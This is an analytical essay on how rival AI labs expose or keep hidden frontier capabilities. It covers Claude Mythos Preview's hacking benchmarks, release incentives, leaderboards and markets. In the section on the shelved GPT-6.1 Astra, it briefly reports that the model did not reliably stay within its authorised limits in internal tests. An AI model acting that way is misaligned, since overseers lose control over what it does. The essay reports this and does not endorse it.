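A developer can expose a hidden model's abilities by training a public model on its outputs. Anthropic notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. If DeepSeek had kept R1 internal and released only the distilled 32-billion-parameter version, rivals could still have acquired much of R1's mathematical skill by querying that version.

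But the public would have gained too, because it could have seen a model score 72.6% on the AIME. This route therefore reveals the part of the advance that carries over to the smaller public model. The rest would stay hidden, and users might reasonably mistake the smaller model's limits for the limits of what the company can build.

Staff who change jobs take ideas with them, and California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers who had worked on its reasoning models. Such researchers can tell a new employer that a method works and roughly how to do it, which is most of what rivals learned from the o1 announcement, but they can't legally bring the training data or the model. If the gossip Shlegeris passed on is right, though, OpenAI's competitors did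 not learn of its reasoning work this way.

Published papers are less help in replicating a hidden advance, because a company that wants to keep the advance secret won't publish the crucial part. But papers can still give every company the same methods to build on. Before o1 came out, for example, any of DeepSeek's competitors could have tried its published GRPO algorithm on a larger model. A rival may therefore use published methods to reach the same advance without either company knowing about the other's work.

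Someone who stole a model's weights would no longer need the developer to provide access. They could run the model, read its full reasoning and distil it without limits or detection. A frontier model's weights are harder to smuggle out than an idea because the files are so large, but it is possible. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of an unpublished Mistral model, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was real. A public leak like that immediately exposes a hidden capability to anyone who can run the model. But a government or company that stole weights for its own use would have strong reasons to keep quiet, so the capability could spread to a second owner without the public knowing.

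## Claude Mythos Preview and the rivals that followed

Claude Mythos Preview is a language model that Anthropic began using internally in February 2026. Anthropic never put it on general sale, mainly because it was so good at breaking into software. The case is a better test than DeepSeek-R1 of whether rivals expose hidden advances, because competitors could not buy Mythos Preview or openly query it. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking results, within two months of Anthropic's staff getting Mythos Preview. By then the public knew about Mythos Preview, first from a leak and then from Anthropic.

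### From February to June

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an unusually exact date, 24 February, for when staff got an early version of the model. Early signs in training had suggested that the model was very capable, so Anthropic reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had held such a review. The date only approximates the start of the holding time, because the people training the model must have seen some of its abilities sooner and Anthropic kept improving it afterwards.

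METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos in March, and a few customers were trying the model by the end of the month. The public learned of it on 26 March because Anthropic had mistakenly left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who searched for them. Its website management system made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that one of the files was a draft announcement of the model. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos, which scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing its most capable model yet.

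This leak was much more informative than the ones about GPT-4 or Q\*, because it contained Anthropic's own description of the model's abilities. But it included no test scores that outsiders could check. It also came from a draft Anthropic was preparing to publish, so it probably revealed the news only 12 days early.

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and published its system card, the company's first for a model it was not selling generally. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity. Ordinary customers had to wait for Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported its release on 9 June.

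| Date (2026) | Event | Days since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version | 0 |
| 26 March | Fortune reports the leaked draft | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model, for partners only | 42 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| 8 May | METR publishes its measurement | 73 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone | 105 |

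The public therefore did not know about the model for 30 days, and then knew about it but could not use it for another 75. The total of 105 days is about half as long as OpenAI held GPT-4 before releasing it.

The public's wait to test hacking ability continued past June. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two versions of one model, an update of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners and released Fable 5 to everyone, but Fable 5 does not answer questions about security. People who tried it could see how well it wrote ordinary programs but learned little about the hacking skill that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

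### How far ahead it was

The leaked draft called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for thinking so. After finding a flaw in a program, an attacker has to turn it into something useful, such as a way to read off-limits memory, and usually has to combine several of these pieces to gain control of the machine. Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos Preview could do all of this itself.

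Outside estimates of the jump vary widely. *How good is Mythos?* compares the model with the existing trend on several hacking tests. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, which is almost exactly on trend. Pooling all the tests puts the model within about a month of the trend, but the analysis describes the pooling as a sanity check and notes that most of the tests had too little data to rule out a lead of several months.

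*Over eight months of progress in two* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It converts the rise in score since Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so Mythos Preview's would be

12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

This assumes that the index and the time horizon keep rising together as they had for earlier models. METR's direct measurement could have tested that assumption, but it showed only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the horizon could be 20 hours or 87.

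The two analyses may both be right, because one concerns hacking and the other general ability. Even within hacking, scores on a test of finding flaws can rise steadily while the ability to exploit those flaws jumps. The METR result is more discouraging for anyone hoping to measure a hidden advance through a rival's model. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and the actual model, but still could not say how far the model's abilities extended.

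### GPT-5.5 catches up

In April, the UK's AISI tested Mythos Preview on its 32-step simulated network attack, which the model completed in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for a model that succeeds 3 times out of 10, and about 26% to 88% for one that succeeds 6 times. So either GPT-5.5 or the April version of Mythos Preview could be several times as reliable as the other. The newer version's better result could also be luck. If two identical models make ten attempts each and complete nine in total, one will complete at least three more than the other about 37% of the time.

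The results establish that both models could carry out the whole attack without help, since a model only has to succeed once to show that it can. This is the more important fact for exposing a hidden capability. However, AISI's network is a simulation, and success on one network doesn't show how a model would do on others.

The models also score close together on CyberGym, where GPT-5.5 reached 81.8%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, since GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in a range of tests and its release had not caused a catastrophe. Whether Anthropic exaggerated matters little to the question of secrecy, because if GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, either OpenAI had closed the gap quickly or the gap had never been large.

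OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement and 28 days after the leak. That is far too short a time to plan and train a frontier model, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before it could learn anything from either. It also could not have distilled Mythos Preview. This makes GPT-5.5 much better evidence of independent progress than R1, whose developer had seen o1 four months earlier.

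If the two models were equally good at hacking, OpenAI caught up within 58 days of Anthropic's staff getting the early version. It probably took less time, because OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 internally for a while before releasing it. OpenAI may even have had its model first. Release dates are misleading here too. GPT-5.5 came out 47 days before Fable 5, so anyone comparing only the models on general sale would have thought OpenAI was ahead.

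If Anthropic had said nothing and nobody had found the draft, the public could still have used a comparable model on 23 April, and AISI's tests in May would have shown that AI could complete the 32-step attack. The capability would have stayed hidden for two to three months rather than one. That is short compared with the 19 months a rival took to pass GPT-4, and it supports the view that close competitors now limit how long a secret can last.

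But OpenAI may have chosen its release date partly because of the publicity around Mythos. Sixteen days is too short to build a model but long enough to bring a launch forward. GPT-5.5 alone would also have given nobody a reason to think that Anthropic had had a similar model since February. People would have learned what AI could do, but they would have credited OpenAI with the advance and not known that Anthropic was already testing a newer version.

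### When anyone could download it

The first claims that open-weight models could match Mythos Preview were based on a much easier task. Researchers showed small open-weight models passages of code in which Mythos Preview had already found flaws, and tested whether they could recognise the flaws. Success at this is weak evidence that a small model could have found the same flaws unaided, because most of the difficulty is in choosing which passage to examine.

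Suppose a hypothetical program has 10,000 passages, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model recognises the flaw 90% of the time, but it also wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of the sound passages. If it is tested only on the flawed passage, the model looks excellent. If it has to search the whole program, it will raise about 500 false alarms, and somebody has to check every report. The model would still have to build a working exploit, the ability that most worried Anthropic.

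A more serious competitor, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, appeared in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai had announced the model and would withhold its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models able to build complete exploits, as Mythos Preview had, were no longer limited to a few trusted users.

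Anthropic ran the comparison on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kumari (2026) gives the counts in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds results from a second, internal test in which the model must take control of a running program. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own CyberGym figure for GLM-5.3.

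| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 83.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (complete exploits) | 56 of 410 | – | 50 of 410 |
| Anthropic's internal exploit test | 6% | – | 4% |
| AISI's 32-step simulated attack | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |

On ExploitBench the success rates are 13.7% and 12.2%. The 1.5-point difference is smaller than the standard error, which is about 2.3 points even if all the attempts were independent. On the internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on only four of 100 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none, but four successes against none in 100 tasks each could still be chance. The ExploitBench result is the stronger evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up.

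Anthropic also had security researchers work with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws in software. According to Kumari, the model found several flaws in one browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. This test was closer to real use than a benchmark, but people were guiding the model.

Anthropic has mixed motives for saying that GLM-5.3 is so capable. It wants governments to restrict such models, and a frightening Chinese one helps its case. On the other hand, it gains nothing commercially by announcing that a free competitor has nearly matched the model it had called too dangerous to sell. Z.ai was more modest about one part of the comparison. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports Z.ai's admission that the model was better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting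 them in depth. Against Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores were 54.4% to 78.0%. (These are much higher than the rates of complete exploits, presumably because the benchmark also gives credit for milestones along the way.)

By the end of August 2026, an open-weight model had roughly reached Mythos Preview's level at building browser exploits. Z.ai announced the model 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 171 days after Anthropic's staff got the early version. Both gaps fall within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in July for weaker models.

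It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 could complete a long attack on a network. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, trailed further on AISI's simulated networks than on short tasks, and a model can be good at exploiting one program without being able to carry out a 32-step plan. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 in general ability, at least on Artificial Analysis's index, which means it had also passed Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model on general sale.

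Z.ai probably did not give GLM-5.3 its hacking skill by copying Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had seen nobody try to distil that model. However, Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, notes that an unauthorised group got past the access restrictions on the day Mythos Preview was announced. Z.ai may have distilled Opus 4.6, as Anthropic alleges, but that model failed every task in the internal exploit test, so imitating its answers can hardly explain how GLM-5.3 solved the tasks it did. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributed the new skill to more reinforcement learning. As with R1, additional training on a good base model produced a large gain.

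Z.ai knew what it was trying to match because Anthropic had announced Mythos. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restrictions on Mythos, arguing that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have such tools too. If Anthropic had kept Mythos entirely secret, Z.ai would have had less reason to concentrate on hacking or to advertise the result.

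### The lead that Anthropic says it gave up

On 21 October Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record in an X post replying to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and waited until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking, to make them generally available. By waiting, he wrote, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

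Amodei was answering the accusation that Anthropic put winning the race ahead of safety, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. His post gives no way to check how long the lead was. A lead of several months at hacking is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 58 days after Anthropic's staff got their early version. Anthropic could have been further ahead in general ability, but Fable 5 was practically tied with GPT-5.5 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index when Anthropic released it in June. Anthropic may have had a long lead in February and lost it while waiting, as Amodei says, or OpenAI may have been close behind all along. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing when OpenAI first had GPT-5.5 running internally.

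Anthropic gave up a lead in the models on sale. Its staff used Mythos Preview from 24 February onward, and by May it had the newer version that completed 6 of AISI's 10 attempts. A developer that withholds a model from customers loses sales and lets competitors release first, but this doesn't slow its own research. Anthropic could have lost its whole public lead by June while staying as far ahead internally as it had been in February.

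## What laboratories announce and what they hold back

A developer that finishes a leading model can sell it, keep it private, or announce what it can do without releasing it. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic did all three in 2026. Their reasons matter because a rival that catches up but keeps its own model private does not expose any hidden capability.

### When it pays to release

The most obvious reason to release a model is money. Anthropic says in a draft of its share prospectus that new models drive customers' use of its services and therefore its revenue, according to the Swedish report *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* in Dagens PS. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest customers can leave because they have no long contract. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi calls the company's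 45% revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 disappointing and points to a period when its models were weaker in practice than its competitors'. New capabilities also help a company justify its next funding round or share listing, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes.

Customers also find things that a developer's own staff miss. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports Anthropic's warning that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and that these may go unnoticed until after release. So a company that withholds a model may not know everything the model can do.

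However, people can misuse a released model, and its developer takes the blame. Rivals can study and distil it, and serving customers takes chips that researchers could have used. Keeping the model internal avoids these problems and gives the developer's researchers a tool nobody else has.

How much a developer gains by waiting depends on its rivals. Anthropic had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei held it back partly to avoid setting off a race. The race began anyway, and waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

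A simple model makes the dependence clearer. Suppose a developer has a finished model and is choosing between releasing it now and waiting a month. It should release now if

S + pF > (1 − p)L + H

S is the month's extra income from having the model on sale. F is what the developer loses if a rival releases first, and p is the chance that one does so during the month. L is the research lead the developer keeps by not letting rivals see or copy the model, which has value only if no rival releases the same thing. H is the extra misuse and blame from releasing today rather than a month later with better safeguards.

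Take these invented values, in billions of dollars: S = 1.5, F = 4, L = 3 and H = 1. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance of a rival release, the two sides are

1.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5 and 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5

and it should release. If it thinks the chance is 10%, they are

1.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.9 and 0.9 × 3 + 1 = 3.7

and it should wait. The break-even chance is about 36%.

Since p is only the developer's guess about its rivals, two companies with identical models and finances can end up either both releasing or both waiting and showing the public nothing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

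A developer can compromise by announcing a result without releasing the model. Suppose the announcement is worth $1 billion in recruits and investor confidence, but gives away a quarter of the research lead because rivals learn that the result is possible. If the lead is worth $3 billion when no rival releases a comparable model, and there is a 10% chance that one does, its expected value is 0.9 × $3 billion = $2.7 billion. The announcement then costs about $0.7 billion and gains $1 billion, so a developer that should not release its model should still announce the result.

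Caution can also attract staff, which makes the trade-off harder to judge. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to seem a good fit.

### Mathematics results without the models

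The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of that year's problems, scoring 35 out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists marked the proofs for OpenAI, which did not release the model.

Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model, and the contest's own coordinators had marked its answers. Two days is far too short for one company to have copied the other. The problems were new that week, so the results also show that both companies had the ability by mid-July, which is unusually good evidence about two unreleased models. They don't show which company had it first.

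On 1 August Google gave paying subscribers a faster version of Deep Think, which reached only bronze-medal level on the same problems in Google's own tests. It gave the gold-level version to a small group of mathematicians and academics. A subscriber who tested the product would therefore have underestimated what Google had, though Google had openly disclosed the stronger version.

DeepSeekMath-V2 was the first open-weight model to reach gold level. DeepSeek published its weights on 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is almost the same as the gap between o1-preview and R1. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he knew of no other model the public could use that had reached gold on the 2025 problems. If he was right, an open-weight developer had overtaken the leading companies in publicly available models for this task. DeepSeek could not have distilled OpenAI's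 model, which was unreleased. But DeepSeek's model attempted the problems months after solutions had appeared online, so comparing its result with those announced in July is not quite fair.

Some of the ability was already publicly available in July. Within days of the contest, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang of the University of California, Los Angeles, got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems by having it repeatedly check and revise its own proofs. At first they gave it a short hint on two of the problems. A model's public scores can therefore understate what it can do with more effort, even when its developer isn't hiding anything.

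OpenAI's announcements in the autumn of 2026 were much harder to match. In September it claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether smooth solutions to them can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto takes the result as the best sign that OpenAI and Anthropic have moved ahead of everyone else. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes claim, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors.

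No rival seems to have claimed a comparable result since, whereas Google took only two days to do so in 2025. OpenAI may have a real lead in mathematics, or a rival may have similar results and see no reason to publish them.

A mathematical proof is unusual evidence because anyone with the skill can check it without access to the model. A company can therefore demonstrate a capability convincingly while giving competitors almost nothing to distil beyond the finished text. OpenAI's manuscripts are a collection of successes, so they don't show how many problems the model failed on, how much computing power each proof took or how good the model is at anything else. OpenAI also chose to publish them, and if it had said nothing, the public would not have learned from any rival's release that a model could do this.

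### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it stopped the GPT-6.1 Astra launch for safety reasons, according to newspaper reports that Dagens PS cites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

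The public learned of the decision from journalists, whose reports concerned a fault and gave little information about how capable the model is. Its name suggests a modest improvement on GPT-6 Astra, but without test scores nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the improvement is or whether a rival has matched it. By late October thezvi was already waiting for a GPT-6.2 Astra.

In this case, H in the inequality is large but L probably is not, because a model that exceeds its authority is also awkward to use for research inside the company. A fault of this kind can delay a release without giving the developer much of a secret advantage.

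### Anthropic's two kinds of delay

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model and held back some models from general release. Press coverage often treated these two decisions as one. For example, Nolan (2026) is mostly about training, but its headline is *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Holding back a finished model widens the gap between what Anthropic has and what the public can see. Postponing training keeps that gap smaller than it would otherwise be, because a model that hasn't been trained has no capabilities to hide.

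Investors were the first to hear that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) of a new frontier model to make its weights and intellectual property harder to steal. The company listed this among the risks in its public prospectus, filed on 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports the warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors. The article treats the pause as having already lasted more than a month, but Amodei later said that pretraining had been due to start in November. When Anthropic filed the prospectus, it had therefore decided on the delay, but the delay had not begun.

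Amodei gave a fuller account of the delay on 30 November in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei now gave improving the model's alignment as a reason alongside security. He said that no incident had prompted it. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had been circulating that weekend, though the company had not confirmed them.

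The hold on releases is much vaguer. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says Anthropic put off the general release of "some" frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse, while Freedom Bunker describes a halt to all new frontier releases. Neither names a model. The hold could apply only to the Mythos line, which Anthropic already restricts to trusted partners, or to a newer model that nobody outside the company has seen. If it applies to a newer model, Anthropic told the public that it had a better model but not how much better it was.

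The training delay is also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It still argues that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another reader replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it.

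Both could be right. The delay may be real and still have little effect, especially since smaller-scale research continues, according to Business Today. Amodei himself calls six weeks "very substantial", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Some of the accompanying security work makes any future secret easier to keep. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. There are good reasons for this, since a thief could run a stolen model without safeguards. But the same measures close off leaks and copying, two ways outsiders might have learned of a hidden advance.

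### Who kept releasing

Google did not noticeably slow its releases. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an Artificial Analysis index of coding agents. Moonshot kept publishing weights with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon did so with Ergo.

Anthropic also kept releasing models after Amodei called on the industry to slow down on 12 September. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources who said the company was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum since the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. Dagens PS reports that Anthropic said its call for a slower pace concerned future models able to automate AI research completely. The company released Claude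 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Anthropic released a new model ten days after its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and after a rival's launch had hurt the company. This is very clear evidence of commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that Anthropic released the best model it had.

### Whether developers follow their rivals

If competition drives disclosure, developers should work hardest where competitors beat them. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, tested this with ratings from LM Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The ratings work like those in chess, and on the usual scale a model 100 points ahead of another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

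The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. For eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, Raman and colleagues compared how far a developer trailed its best rival before a new release with how much the release improved its rating:

improvement = developer's usual gain in the category + general gain in the category that quarter + β × gap

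The estimated β was 0.48, meaning that a developer ten points further behind in a category improved by about 4.8 points more in that category, after the two general terms accounted for ordinary progress. The estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to measure.

A pattern like this can arise by chance. If a model happens to score below its true level, its successor will seem to catch up even if nobody tried to close the gap. Raman and colleagues checked for this and found that noise alone did not explain it. They also found that the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. They do not claim that the leaderboard caused any of this, and their data can't show whether it did.

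Unreleased models don't appear on leaderboards. Suppose a developer trails the best public model in mathematics by 20 points, while the leader has an internal model another 100 points ahead. If β did measure how developers respond to what they see, the visible gap would lead to 0.48 × 20 ≈ 10 points of extra improvement, while the full gap would have led to 0.48 × 120 ≈ 58. In that case, withholding a model would also keep rivals from knowing where to work harder.

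Another of the study's findings partly undercuts this. Developers caught up mainly in areas where they were weak, and less because a particular rival was unusually strong. A company can discover that it is bad at mathematics without seeing anyone's secret model, so rivals would probably keep improving in the leader's hidden field, though with less urgency and without knowing how far behind they were.

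### What markets did

Investors are another source of pressure, and two studies examine how markets moved around releases. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares R1 with Kimi K3:

| Change in price | DeepSeek-R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 (US shares, mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
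| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (pre-listing futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-listing futures) | – | −1.8% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |

After DeepSeek released R1, investors sold shares in chip makers because the model's low reported costs suggested that AI would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 was priced much like other leading models, and after its release the largest share-price losses were at Chinese laboratories that compete with its developer, Moonshot. One competitor, Z.ai, had the highest-scoring open-weight model until then.

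The second episode suggests that a large F is realistic, meaning that companies with similar models to sell can lose a good part of their value within days when a rival releases first. Moonshot meanwhile had more demand than it could serve and temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. American companies responded with rapid product releases, as the competitive account predicts. Taboga warns that other news was also moving prices, including a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either model.

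Investors took several days to work out the significance of R1, even though anyone could download its weights. The model came out on 20 January, and prices moved mainly from the 24th, after outside analyses and figures on its use had circulated.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied US government bonds around 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points within 15 trading days either side of a typical closed release, and rose by about the same amount around a typical open-weight release. The contrast is odd because both kinds of release show progress in the same technology. Investors may expect the gains to go to different people, or release dates may happen to coincide with other events. The windows are so long that an average trading day falls inside about two of them. Björkegren's main method allows for this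 overlap, but 47 releases is a small sample.

Neither study measures what a developer gains by releasing a model. In the bond study, Björkegren found no meaningful link between the size of the movement in bonds and how good the model was or how close it was to the frontier. Bond traders' reactions to a rival's release would therefore be a poor guide to how much the leader might be holding back.

There is less evidence on how investors treat a company that waits. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the announcement. At least investors did not punish the delay.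 If investors had come to expect such delays, a company would have one less reason to hurry.

### Competition or shared caution

On one reading of the past year, competition leaves developers little choice but to release their models. Anthropic asked for a slowdown, then released Opus 5.5 within days. American companies answered Kimi K3 with new products, and Google kept releasing models while its two main competitors hesitated. A company gains little by keeping a capability secret when a rival is about to reveal it, so companies release while they can still be first.

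On the other reading, the pressure is weakening where it matters most. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in the same autumn. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. If statements like these lead each company to expect the others to wait, each has less to lose by waiting, even without a formal agreement.

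A model's value for research also gives its developer a reason to wait. In the invented example, doubling L from 3 to 6 raises the break-even chance of a rival release from 36% to 55%, so a developer that would have released at 50% now waits. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company that believes this should assign L a high value.

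I think the first reading is right about ordinary products and the second is right about the models whose secrecy would be most worrying. A company only has to offer something slightly better than its rivals do to keep its customers, and that may be well short of the best it can build. Anthropic could sell Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 while holding other models back, and OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra while withholding a model that is better at mathematics. Competition therefore limits how far a company's public models can fall behind its rivals' public models, but not how far they can fall behind its own unreleased ones.

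Only a rival model that beats the public ones by a wide margin would, once released, remove the commercial advantage of the models the leader is holding back. In the autumn of 2026 Google looked like the company most likely to release such a model, but nobody outside Google knows whether it, too, was holding back something better than Gemini 4 Neon.

Laws like those Amodei wants would weaken the check further. If regulators could block releases across the industry, developers would expect fewer surprises from rivals and have less reason to hurry. His proposals would replace the check with compulsory testing and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators, but thezvi writes that neither has yet given them that much access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

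## Two laboratories and undisclosed weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two close competitors had reached a similar capability within the same few months, and neither had exposed the other. The public first heard about it through rumours, then from the US government, and finally from the companies.

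### Problems that are hard to reverse

Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secrets. A website publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a private key that unlocks it. The owner of a private key can also use it to sign a file, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Browsers rely on such signatures to confirm that a bank's site belongs to the bank.

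The two keys are mathematically related, so the system is safe only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Metz explains in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that most current systems depend on one of two problems. The first is factoring, which protects a system called RSA. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but recovering 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes some searching. In 2048-bit RSA, the product has about 617 digits, and the search would take many trillions of years. The second problem uses points on an elliptic curve. A computer can quickly add n copies of a point P to get a point Q = nP, but there is no known practical way to find n from P and Q alone.

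Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers trust both because decades of attacks have failed, but a faster method could exist that nobody has noticed. The companies said their models had found weaknesses of this sort in the underlying mathematics. A software patch can't fix such a weakness, so the remedy is to move to systems that use different problems.

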